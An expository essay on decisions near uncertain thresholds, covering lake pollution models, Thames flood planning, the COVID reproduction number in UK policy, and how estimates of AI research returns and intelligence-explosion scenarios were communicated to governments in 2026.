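A university exercise based on the article, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), simulates Strategy A and a cautious alternative, Strategy G, which starts with pollution of 0.01 and adds at most 0.01 a year. The instructor had to guess G's settings from a graph and couldn't reproduce every result in the article, so the figures are only illustrative. The bottom row adds a third choice, never polluting, which has zero benefit whatever the threshold.

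| | Benefit if threshold is 0.9 | Benefit if threshold is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| Strategy G | 7.3 | −17.4 |
| No pollution | 0 | 0 |

If these were the only two possible thresholds, Strategy A would have the highest expected benefit when the chance of the lower one was below 2.6 per cent. Strategy G would be best between 2.6 and 29 per cent, and releasing no pollution would be best above 29 per cent. Two scientists who put the chance at 5 and 25 per cent should therefore both recommend Strategy G, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five.

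Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust strategy: giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the optimum when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough alternatives. The table shows why the alternatives matter. Without G, the town would have to choose between Strategy A and no pollution, and the choice would flip at a 4.7 per cent chance of the low threshold. With G available as a good compromise, the exact probability matters much less.

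### Maximin, minimax regret and info-gap

Several decision rules need no probabilities. Heal and Millner (2017) survey criteria for environmental decisions when objective probabilities aren't available, and the simplest are easy to apply to the same town.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are −310.8, −17.4 and 0, so under maximin the town shouldn't pollute. The choice doesn't depend on how unlikely the worst case is or how much the town gives up to avoid it. It would be the same even if the town stood to gain 10,000 from Strategy A at the high threshold.

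Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the town considers only A and G, A's largest regret is 293 and G's is 8, so the town chooses G. Adding the no-pollution option raises G's largest regret to 17.4, because the best the town can do at the low threshold is now 0 rather than −17.4. Never polluting has a largest regret of 15.2, the benefit forgone if the threshold is high. It narrowly becomes the best choice under this rule, although nothing about G or the lake has changed. A regret calculation always depends on the list of alternatives, so someone who controls the list can influence the result.

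*Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) sets out info-gap theory, which starts from the best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan fails. Without random variation in natural inflow, the lake settles at 0.66 if the town pollutes at 0.43 a year, so the plan works as long as the estimate of 0.8 is no more than 0.14 too high. At 0.2 a year, the lake settles at 0.375 and the estimate can be 0.425 too high. The town can then decide how much income to give up for more protection from error.

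This presents the trade-off clearly, but it measures every tolerance from the estimate of 0.8. If that estimate is badly wrong, even a large tolerance may be too small. For example, a plan to pollute at 0.2 a year would fail at a threshold of 0.3. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) criticises info-gap as a local sensitivity analysis around a few actions the user has chosen beforehand.

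### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making tests plans against many possible futures, starting from a proposed plan instead of a best estimate. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as choosing actions that manage uncertainty, without relying on science to remove it first. The lake equation is simple enough to show each step.

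The town first has to agree on what it wants, what it can do and what it doesn't know. Suppose it wants the lake to stay clear indefinitely and plans to add 0.03 units of phosphorus a year. It doesn't know how fast the lake loses phosphorus or how much flows in naturally.

The analyst then generates the futures. A real study might use tens of thousands, but three natural inflows (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03) and a wide range of loss rates are enough here.

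After stress-testing the plan in all the futures, the analyst looks for a simple description of those in which the lake turns murky. This step is called scenario discovery. For this lake, the description is a limit on b at each level of natural inflow.

| Natural inflow | Adding 0.03 a year fails if b is below | Adding 0.01 a year fails if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
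| 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The town can now ask its scientists whether b might be below 0.44, which is a much more manageable question than how probable eutrophication is. If they can rule that out and natural inflow is no more than 0.02, the original plan is fine. If they can't rule it out, the town revises the plan, perhaps by cutting its pollution to 0.01, and tests it again. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes repeating these steps until they produce a robust strategy that performs well enough. The limits in the table are critical values for the decision, and none of them equals 0.5, the value of b at which a lake becomes able to recover.

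Singh, Reed and Keller ran a much larger version on a lake with b at 0.42. They drew 10,000 century-long futures from each of nine probability distributions for the natural inflow. They gave the town five objectives, including overall benefit, the interests of current and future residents, clean water, and reliably staying below the critical level.

A plan that maximised benefit on the assumption of perfect foresight scored only 11 per cent for reliability once the natural inflow varied. A plan that maximised expected benefit under one known distribution scored 98 per cent, but it did much worse on every objective when the researchers tested it against all nine distributions. A search over all five objectives produced another 399 plans, and no other plan could beat any of them on all five. Singh and colleagues then measured robustness as the share of futures in which a plan met all the residents'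 minimum requirements. Residents see the trade-offs before they set those requirements because people often don't know what they would accept until they see what they would have to give up.

### Letting the lake set the limit

A fixed schedule doesn't use the measurements the town will take of its lake every year. In *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017) had a computer search for rules instead of schedules. A rule gives the permitted pollution for each level of phosphorus in the lake. They found that rules gave better and more robust trade-offs than fixed schedules, and took far less computation to find.

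A simple rule shows how much this can help. Suppose natural inflow is 0.02 and the town adds 0.03 in any year when X is below 0.25 and nothing otherwise. At b = 0.42, adding 0.03 every year would ruin the lake by the 53rd year. Under the rule, the town has to stop for only one year in eight, and the lake stays clear indefinitely. At b = 0.35, X takes longer to fall back below 0.25, so the town can pollute in only one year out of four, but the lake is still safe. The town doesn't need to know which value of b is right, because the rule makes it wait longer when the lake clears more slowly.

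The rule fails at b = 0.30. By the time X passes 0.25, natural inflow and recycling together already exceed what the lake can lose, so X keeps rising even after the town stops polluting. A lower trigger would have helped, but the town would have had to stop polluting more often in lakes that didn't need the lower trigger. A rule therefore reduces how much the town has to know in advance, but the town still has to know something.

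Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of searching for robust plans, using fixed schedules and two kinds of adaptive rule. Searches that took more account of robustness from the start found more robust plans. Testing for robustness only at the end can't recover cautious plans that the search has already discarded.

### Signposts and triggers on the Thames

A town can adjust its pollution every year, but a flood barrier takes decades to plan and build. For slow decisions like this, planners use adaptive pathways. They map out several sequences of measures, begin with steps that keep later options open, and decide in advance what evidence would make them switch. They watch a measurement such as sea level, called a signpost, and start an agreed action when it reaches a set value, called a trigger.

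The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan launched in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding. The defences include the Thames Barrier, eight other major barriers and more than 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. In 2012, nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100. Building for the worst case immediately might have wasted a lot of money, but London might have been left exposed if the defences were built for a middling forecast.

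The plan instead spreads the decision out over time. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says officials check indicators every five years, including the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes at risk, wildlife habitat and the latest sea level projections. They revise the plan itself every ten years. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that they can move to a different pathway if projections rise significantly. According to the Agency's *Aims and objectives*, the largest choice, how to protect the estuary at the end of the century, can wait until 2040, though the Agency wants to speed up the preparations for it.

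A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose a wall will be too low once the sea has risen another 300 millimetres. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and raising the wall takes 15 years, work has to start when 75 millimetres of margin remain. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year and the work takes 25 years, it has to start when 200 millimetres remain. The wall becomes too low at the same sea level in both cases, but the trigger comes much sooner in the second.

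Both inputs have worsened. The ten-year review, summarised in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, confirmed in 2021 that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades. Most defences were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* adds that upgrades will take significantly longer than planners had thought, and that some defences need raising earlier. If the plan had been fixed in 2012, planners would have had no scheduled occasion to discover these changes.

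The reviews also corrected mistakes in the plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the projected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 fell from 1,200 hectares to 598 after officials rechecked it. The plan has to outlast many governments, and officials have kept to its review schedule so far, with reviews in 2016 and 2021 and a summary of the 15-year review in August 2026.

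Carrying out the agreed action is harder than monitoring. The Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences, so most of the walls it may need to raise belong to others. A trigger is of little use if the agency can't make those owners act.

### Which futures to include

All of these methods depend on someone's choice of what to test. Singh, Reed and Keller ran 90,000 futures, but they varied only the natural inflow and kept b at 0.42 in every one. If b were 0.35, the largest safe inflow would be about a third lower, and a plan that had passed in most of those futures might ruin the lake. Running more futures would not reveal this risk unless b also varied.

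Even when analysts vary the right quantity, the share of futures in which a plan fails depends on the range they choose. The plan to add 0.03 a year with natural inflow at 0.02 fails if the loss rate b is below 0.44. If an analyst spreads the futures evenly over loss rates from 0.35 to 0.6, the plan fails in 34 per cent of them, but over a range from 0.4 to 0.8 it fails in only 9 per cent. Neither figure is a probability, and nor was the 49 per cent of draws in Tadepalli's calibration. The limit of 0.44 is the same in both analyses, which is a good reason to report the conditions for failure and to treat the share of failures with suspicion.

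### Probabilities by another name

Some economists doubt that a threshold calls for special methods. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) points out that when people are uncertain where a threshold lies, the chance of crossing it rises smoothly as they approach it, so they can weight each outcome by its probability as usual.

The argument is right as far as it goes, and it doesn't always favour taking risks. Suppose Lempert and Collins's town thinks every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely. Letting the lake rise from 0.30 to 0.31 adds a one-in-sixty chance of crossing. Crossing there would leave the lake murky for the rest of the century, a loss of about 325, so the expected loss is 5.4. The extra pollution is worth about 0.26. To maximise expected value, the town should therefore stop before 0.3. Strategy A looked best because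 the town was so confident in its estimate of 0.8. With a wider distribution, the same method would have given a cautious answer.

Greater uncertainty can also make people less cautious. Singh, Quinn and colleagues describe earlier work on the lake in which decision-makers first cut their pollution as the threshold became less certain, then went back to polluting heavily when it became very uncertain. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, each unit of pollution cut does little to reduce the chance of crossing it.

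The argument for the other methods is that people in the town don't agree on a distribution, and averaging their opinions wouldn't settle the disagreement. But these methods don't avoid probabilities entirely, because once the stress test shows that a plan fails if b is below 0.44, the town still has to decide whether such a low value is likely enough to justify protecting against it. Lempert and Collins make this judgment explicit by giving weight z to the town's best estimate and 1 − z to the worst case. With the exercise's figures for A and G, Strategy A wins only if the odds in favour of the estimate are better than about 37 to 1. People in the town may well agree that they aren't that confident in the estimate, even if they can't agree on a probability.

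Choosing which futures to include is also a judgement about probability. An analyst who leaves out a threshold of 0.1 in effect gives it a probability of zero. Maximin is the most sensitive to this choice, since adding one disastrous future can change its recommendation, however unlikely that future is.

### Learning about the threshold too late

Adaptive plans work only if the evidence arrives in time. In Lempert and Collins's model, the town learns about its threshold mainly by getting close to it. According to ENGS 199.20's restatement of their equation, the error in each measurement of the threshold is 0.05 when the lake is at the threshold, 0.14 when it is 0.1 below and 2.7 when it is 0.2 below. The threshold can lie only between 0.3 and 0.9, so a measurement with an error of 2.7 is useless.

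Singh, Quinn and colleagues simulated a lake with b at 0.42 and gave four statistical methods a noisy measurement of its phosphorus every year. The methods started with estimates that overstated how much pollution the lake could take. When the town raised its pollution every 20 years, the lake passed the point of no return in year 45. Two of the methods gave a weak but correct warning throughout. A third, which is usually among the most accurate, lowered its estimate of the risk over the first two decades and gave a warning only between the second and third. On average, none reached certainty before year 45. The methods learned fastest close to the flip, when the measurements finally began to distinguish one kind of lake from another.

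A manager who had acted on the stronger warnings could still have saved the lake, which is more encouraging than the usual summary of this research. But the simulated methods had the correct equation and lacked only the values in it, while real managers may have the wrong equation. In a 2003 study by Peterson and colleagues, which both of Singh's papers discuss, managers chose between two models of a lake, both wrong, and updated their beliefs as measurements came in. The lake collapsed repeatedly. Long clear periods gave the managers good reason, given their beliefs, to allow more pollution.

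Carpenter and colleagues found the same cycle when they added elections to a model. Residents elected a board of environmentalists and members who favoured slightly more pollution. The second group usually had more seats just before an outbreak of high phosphorus, and the environmentalists gained seats after it. Changing the voting rules altered how often outbreaks occurred but never prevented them, because phosphorus kept accumulating in the sediment while the water looked fine. A trigger based only on measurements of the water would miss this buildup.

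Some researchers hope to detect a threshold without knowing the equation. A system close to a flip recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should vary more, and each should be closer to the one before. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes two successes. Sediment from one lake showed that, years before the final change, the lake had flickered between clear and murky. A Wisconsin lake became more variable as researchers deliberately pushed it towards a flip. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) are much less hopeful about lake records in general. Those records are often short, and researchers running a deliberate experiment have the advantage of knowing that a flip is coming.

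A town could follow the experimenters and raise its pollution a little to learn more. Singh, Quinn and colleagues think controlled increases might lead to better management, at least in a model, but a town with one lake can't repeat the experiment if it goes wrong. Their simulations also included a town that kept its pollution steady at a safe level. After a century of measurements, none of the four methods had identified the lake's true loss rate or recycling exponent. All four still led to the correct conclusion that the lake would stay clear, because the pollution was low enough to be safe for every value that had not been ruled out.

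## The reproduction number in British COVID policy

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government published a new estimate of the reproduction number, R, every week for almost two years, whereas a town beside a lake might learn only once a year how close it is to a threshold. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. The threshold is one, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Infections grow when R is above one and decline when it is below one.

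| R | New infections in the tenth generation after that | Total over the ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5,900 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 17,500 |

If a generation lasts 6.5 days, ten generations take about nine weeks. Over that time, the difference between a reproduction number of 0.9 and one of 1.1 matters a great deal, but the difference between 0.99 and 1.01 has little effect. Starting from 1,000 infections, the tenth generation has 904 infections at 0.99 and 1,105 at 1.01.

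### Suppression and mitigation in Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The report used R to distinguish two strategies. Suppression meant pushing R below one and holding it there until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. Mitigation meant slowing the spread and protecting the most vulnerable, but leaving R above one while immunity built up.

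Ferguson and colleagues simulated individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others in a population with no immunity and no precautions (a quantity called R0), and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. If nobody changed their behaviour, which they called unlikely, about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die. In the simulations, the best mitigation policy halved deaths and cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds, but that demand was still at least eight times what hospitals could supply. They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

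They had reached this view only in the previous few days, partly because they had doubled their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, based on experience in Italy and Britain. Even with the old estimate, demand under mitigation would have been about four times capacity, so the case against mitigation depended less on the new estimate than the timing suggests.

The choice of measures for suppression was more sensitive to the reproduction number. The table gives peak demand for intensive care beds, of which Britain had about 5,000, when distancing starts once there are 100 intensive care cases a week. Both policies in the table include home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone.

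| R0 | Deaths with no measures | Peak beds, schools open | Peak beds, schools closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 3,500 | 1,300 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 7,700 | 1,600 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 11,000 | 1,800 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 16,000 | 1,800 |

With schools open, hospitals coped at an R0 of 2.0 but not at 2.2. Closing schools let them cope across the whole range, so a government willing to do that didn't need to know R0 precisely. But this result depended on the assumption that children pass on the virus as much as adults do.

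The team also simulated policies with a trigger. In one example, distancing and school closures started when weekly intensive care cases passed 100 and stopped when they fell to 50. Like the rule for polluting a lake, this policy adjusts to an unknown parameter, because restrictions stay on longer if R0 is higher. The trigger has to be low because a measure affects hospital cases only two to three weeks after it starts. At an R0 of 2.6, the highest safe trigger was 200 intensive care cases a week.

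That lag made the speed of growth as important as the choice of strategy. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. A two-week delay multiplies infections about sevenfold if they double every five days, and elevenfold if they double every four.

Critics later attacked the program behind the report. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, released files for reproducing the report's tables, and CODECHECK, a scheme for checking published computations, issued a certificate for them. The certificate shows that the program gives the stated results, but it does not show that people would have behaved as the program assumed.

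### R becomes a public target

On 10 May 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a five-level COVID alert system and said that R and the number of cases would primarily determine the level. The accompanying graphic showed the level as the sum of the two. The Spectator Australia's *How Number 10 should illustrate its Covid alert formula* (2020) recounts the mockery that followed. With 183,000 infections and an R of 0.7, the alert level would be 183,000.7 on a scale of one to five. A catastrophic rise in R to 3 would add only 2.3. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it?* (2020) called the presentation mathematically illiterate but agreed that the government had picked the two most relevant quantities.

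A more serious fault was that the government had announced the alert levels before anyone had decided which readings would trigger a change. The next day, the UK government (2020) showed slides that matched each level to an action, from routine monitoring to tighter distancing. But the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body due to open in June, still had to work out the criteria for moving between levels, according to its *COVID-19 alert level change criteria* (2020).

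SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), produced the weekly figure for R. University groups and Public Health England each estimated R differently. In Science Museum Group's *Coronavirus from R to lifting lockdown*, one modeller describes working backwards from deaths, which came an average of 23 days after infection. Surveys of people's contacts lagged by only about a week but depended on people reporting their behaviour honestly. Random swab tests measured infections directly but found very few when the virus was less widespread.

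At first the modelling groups agreed on a range for the reproduction number by discussion. *Chapter 5* of the technical report on the pandemic by the UK's chief medical officers and their colleagues says that SPI-M-O began combining the groups' estimates statistically in about May 2020. SPI-M-O gave equal weight to at least three models, and often more than ten, and rounded the resulting 90 per cent range to one decimal place, which is coarse for a quantity whose threshold is one.

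### Four decisions near the threshold

The government first published R on 15 May 2020, in the week when England began to ease its first lockdown. The Government Office for Science's *Government publishes latest R number* gives the UK range a week later as 0.7 to 1.0. SAGE was confident that R wasn't above one, but the data predated the easing. On 4 May, SPI-M-O had warned in its *Consensus view on the potential relaxing of social distancing measures* (2020) that infections in hospitals and care homes made it very difficult to estimate R in the wider community.

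On 17 July 2020, Johnson (2020), in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, cited a UK range for R of 0.7 to 0.9 as evidence of steady progress. Casinos, bowling alleys and skating rinks in England were due to reopen on 1 August. On 29 July, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) put R in England at 0.8 to 1.0, but added that the group had no confidence that R was below one. Models that used recent test results gave higher values than those that used deaths, and a growing share of tests was positive. The next day, SAGE judged that R was likely to be above one (*SAGE 49 minutes*, 2020).

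On 31 July Johnson postponed the reopening by at least two weeks and extended the rules on face coverings. He still let 2.2 million vulnerable people stop shielding at home. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reports that he relied on an estimated 4,200 new infections a day, up from 3,200 a week earlier. The 95 per cent interval around 4,200 ran from 2,200 to 8,100, so the rise could have been noise.

Johnson was right not to wait for a better estimate. Reopening would itself have raised R. If it added 0.1, ministers needed R to be below 0.9 beforehand to keep it below one, the threshold above which the epidemic would grow, so even proof that R was 0.95 would have been a reason to postpone. Postponing also did little harm to the country as a whole and was easy to reverse, though it did hurt some people, such as the wedding photographer who told the BBC that only three of his 44 bookings remained.

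In late November 2020, during England's second lockdown, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) estimated that infections in England were changing by between −2 and +1 per cent a day. It couldn't yet measure the full effect of restrictions that had begun three weeks earlier. Ministers ended the lockdown on 2 December, as scheduled, and replaced it with stricter regional rules than those in force before it.

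A year later, the Epidemiology Modelling Review Group's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) put England's reproduction number between 0.9 and 1.1, and ministers imposed no new restrictions until the Omicron variant arrived. Most adults had already been vaccinated, so each infection was much less likely to kill. An estimate close to one had led to caution in July 2020 but to no action in November 2021, because a number above one would now do less harm.

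Knowing that R was above one didn't settle what the government should do. In October 2020, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) put R at 1.3 to 1.5 and called it almost certainly above one in every region of England. At an R of 1.4, infections double about every two weeks. SAGE had recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September, but England didn't lock down until 5 November. The official pandemic inquiry's report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), describes a September Treasury briefing that called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" for the economy but didn't analyse the economic cost of letting infections rise.

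### Averages, totals and old data

A national R can be below one when the epidemic is about to grow. Suppose one region has 9,000 infections and an R of 0.8, and another has 1,000 infections and an R of 1.5. The national average is 0.87. Total infections fall from 10,000 to about 8,000 over three generations, while the second region's share rises. They then climb to almost 59,000 by the tenth generation. Regional figures would show this, but they are harder to estimate. In July 2020 SPI-M-O warned that its figures for Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and five of the seven English regions weren't robust enough to guide policy. Its range for R in Northern Ireland was 0.4 to 1.2.

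R also doesn't measure how many people are infected. A country with 100,000 infections and an R of 0.9 still has about 35,000 new infections after ten generations. A country with 1,000 infections and an R of 1.1 has about 2,600, and would take roughly five months to overtake the first. Hospitals in the first country are under far more pressure, even though its R is below one.

The third complaint was that R reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier. It was therefore least reliable just after ministers had changed the rules, which was when they most wanted it.

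The modellers had made most of these criticisms themselves. The first official page included the advice always to consider R alongside the number infected, and SPI-M-O warned in July that R became unreliable when there were few cases. *Chapter 5* acknowledges that R was harder to interpret than case rates or hospital admissions, and that complete data are ultimately more helpful than models. The Royal Society's review *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (August 2020) called for great improvements in data collection as an immediate priority.

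The modellers defended using several models at once. An error in any one model is less likely to mislead when the models agree, and disagreement between them is informative. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, describes the aim in *A consensus of evidence* (2022) as a view that is useful without hiding the uncertainty.

### What the Inquiry found

Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, judged that the consensus approach had worked on balance. Medley told the Inquiry that seeking consensus delayed advice by two days at most. Ferguson remembered a longer delay. His group published an estimate of the virus's death rate on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O didn't include one in a consensus statement until after 1 March. Another modeller, Mark Woolhouse, objected that a single agreed view left out minority opinions and steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Hallett recommended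 that future minutes record how confident the group is and what causes the uncertainty.

The Inquiry was more critical of how politicians used the advice. Ministers often mistook scenarios, which describe what would happen under given assumptions, for forecasts. When the government used worst-case scenarios to justify the second lockdown and events turned out differently, the press blamed the modellers. On 22 July 2020, nine days before Johnson had to decide about the reopening, the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, wrote in his diary that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

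Ministers also claimed, in some form of words, to be "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase blurred the line between advice and decisions. No estimate of R could determine how many bankruptcies or missed school days were worth accepting to prevent a death.

Hallett summarises the response as "too little, too late" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the finding that failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives. Most of that loss came from the first wave, when R was so far above one that a rough estimate was enough to show it.

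### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that the public will stop believing a number if it comes with a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read a short text containing a figure on a topic such as unemployment, migration or global warming. They randomly saw the figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal hedge, such as a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated how certain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

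People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly in response to the verbal hedges. This may be because a vague hedge, unlike a range, leaves readers to guess how wrong the number might be.

This is good evidence that statistical offices can publish ranges safely. It's weaker evidence about R, because most of the figures were simple facts that made no difference to readers' lives. A range for unemployment tells readers much the same thing as a single figure, but a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for R leaves open whether the epidemic is growing.

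*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections reduced trust in some contexts, and playing it down raised support in the short term. But that gain could shrink or reverse when the projections later changed. Britain revised its estimate of R every week, so the estimate wouldn't have seemed certain for long. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of earlier experiments suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters too. Error ranges usually did no harm, while reports that scientists disagreed often did. This supports SPI-M-O's practice of combining its models into one range, though it doesn't show that the range was wide enough.

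### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Charles Manski has argued since *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that analysts routinely claim to know more than they do. In 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski argues that stronger assumptions produce sharper but less believable conclusions, so analysts who want a single number choose assumptions that few people have reason to accept. Rival analysts can choose different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions with equal confidence, as Whitfill and Wu did with two specifications of a single model.

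Manski's main objection is that a policymaker who believes a false point estimate sees no reason to hedge, gather more data or try different policies in different places. In 2020 he recommended varying COVID-19 policies from place to place, so that governments could limit their losses and learn which measures worked.

Publishing a range isn't enough to satisfy Manski, because a range can also depend on strong assumptions. In July 2020 the official range for England had an upper limit of 1.0, yet the scientists who approved it thought R was probably higher. The range came from the models, and the scientists' own view appeared only in the accompanying text. A range of 0.8 to 1.2 would have been vaguer but closer to what they thought, and it would have made the decision to postpone the reopening easier to explain.

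## What governments were told about AI in 2026

In 2026, governments had no official estimate of r, the returns to software research, comparable to the range for R that British ministers received every week during the pandemic. They heard about the possibility of runaway AI progress through research papers, scenarios, role-playing games and speeches, many of which described what might happen without mentioning that it depends on r.

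### An explosion if r stays above 1

On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 others published the paper that explained the threshold to policymakers most directly. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues conclude that once AI does all AI research, progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1. They add that a shortage of compute for experiments might still prevent an explosion, and call the evidence on this mixed. They give no overall probability.

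The paper's main text gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. An endnote gives the 90 per cent intervals, two of which extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The paper doesn't mention the estimates of 0.83 from computer chess or 0.96 from OpenAI's resources. A minister who read only the main text would learn that the uncertainty is "substantial", but could easily conclude that every central estimate was above the threshold of 1.

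The paper calculates that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The calculation uses an r of about 1.39, a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and a λ of 1.40. This value of λ means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, which is unusually optimistic. Tadepalli's model, for instance, caps λ at 1.

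With r still at 1.39, the same calculation gives 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is ½. A government that needs three years to prepare would be too late at 17 or 23 months but not at 44.

Journalists had to summarize all this in a few paragraphs. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote in Axios that, according to the paper, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Olson later reported that an explosion is far from certain and listed possible bottlenecks, but never mentioned r. A reader who stopped early would have mistaken a conditional statement for a forecast. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, kept the word "could", as did Chan and colleagues in their summary for GovAI's website.

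### What happened to the 49 per cent

A month later Tadepalli published a number that was much easier to misquote. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, his model produced an explosion in 49 per cent of random draws. The results section warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, but the abstract gives the figure without the warning. GovAI's web page for the paper reprints the abstract and adds a one-line description.

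| | Full paper | Abstract, also on GovAI's page | One-line description |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion is plausible | yes | yes | yes |
| It occurs in 49 per cent of draws | yes | yes | no |
| The estimate relies on historical trends | yes | yes | no |
| 49 per cent is not a probability | yes | no | no |
| The model omits compute for experiments | yes | no | no |
| Efficiency is the bottleneck in 80 per cent of draws | yes | no | no |

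The one-line description, that a software intelligence explosion (SIE) is "plausible but uncertain", is vague but can't mislead anyone about the odds. The abstract is riskier, because readers can easily mistake "49 per cent of draws" for "a 49 per cent chance". Tadepalli comes close to equating the two in the paper's conclusion, which refers to "the likelihood of being in an SIE, 49% of draws".

News outlets don't seem to have reported the figure as of early December. If they do, journalists who rely on the abstract will find no warning there against calling it a probability.

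### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures for British officials to test their policies against. It groups the futures by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030, and gives no likelihoods for them.

| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | losses in certain sectors and roles | measures contain most harms |
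| Open Frontier | slows | considerable losses | measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | continues | labour markets adapt | systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | continues | widespread losses | relatively strong |
| Take-Off | takes off | widespread losses | misaligned systems pose severe risks |

A minister who knew how fast AI would progress still couldn't tell which of these futures to expect. Security is worse in Open Frontier, where progress slows, than in Augmented Growth, where progress continues and countries agree on international standards.

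The three speeds don't correspond neatly to the three regimes of r either. If r is barely above 1, an explosion could at first look like continued progress, and if r is below 1, full automation could still look like a take-off for a while.

Estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of the Office's work, so readers may supply their own. They could give a take-off a one-in-five chance because it is one of five scenarios, or one in three because it is one of three speeds. Neither count is evidence of how likely a take-off is, because the Office reused its method from 2023, when experts picked the five most diverse and informative scenarios from a shortlist of 13.

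The Office also argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This is too pessimistic about r, because in Tadepalli's model, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove almost half of the doubt. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because a good estimate of r depends on that breakdown.

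The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took an approach similar to the British one. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four scenarios for how AI innovation might advance or slow down, as a baseline for further analysis.

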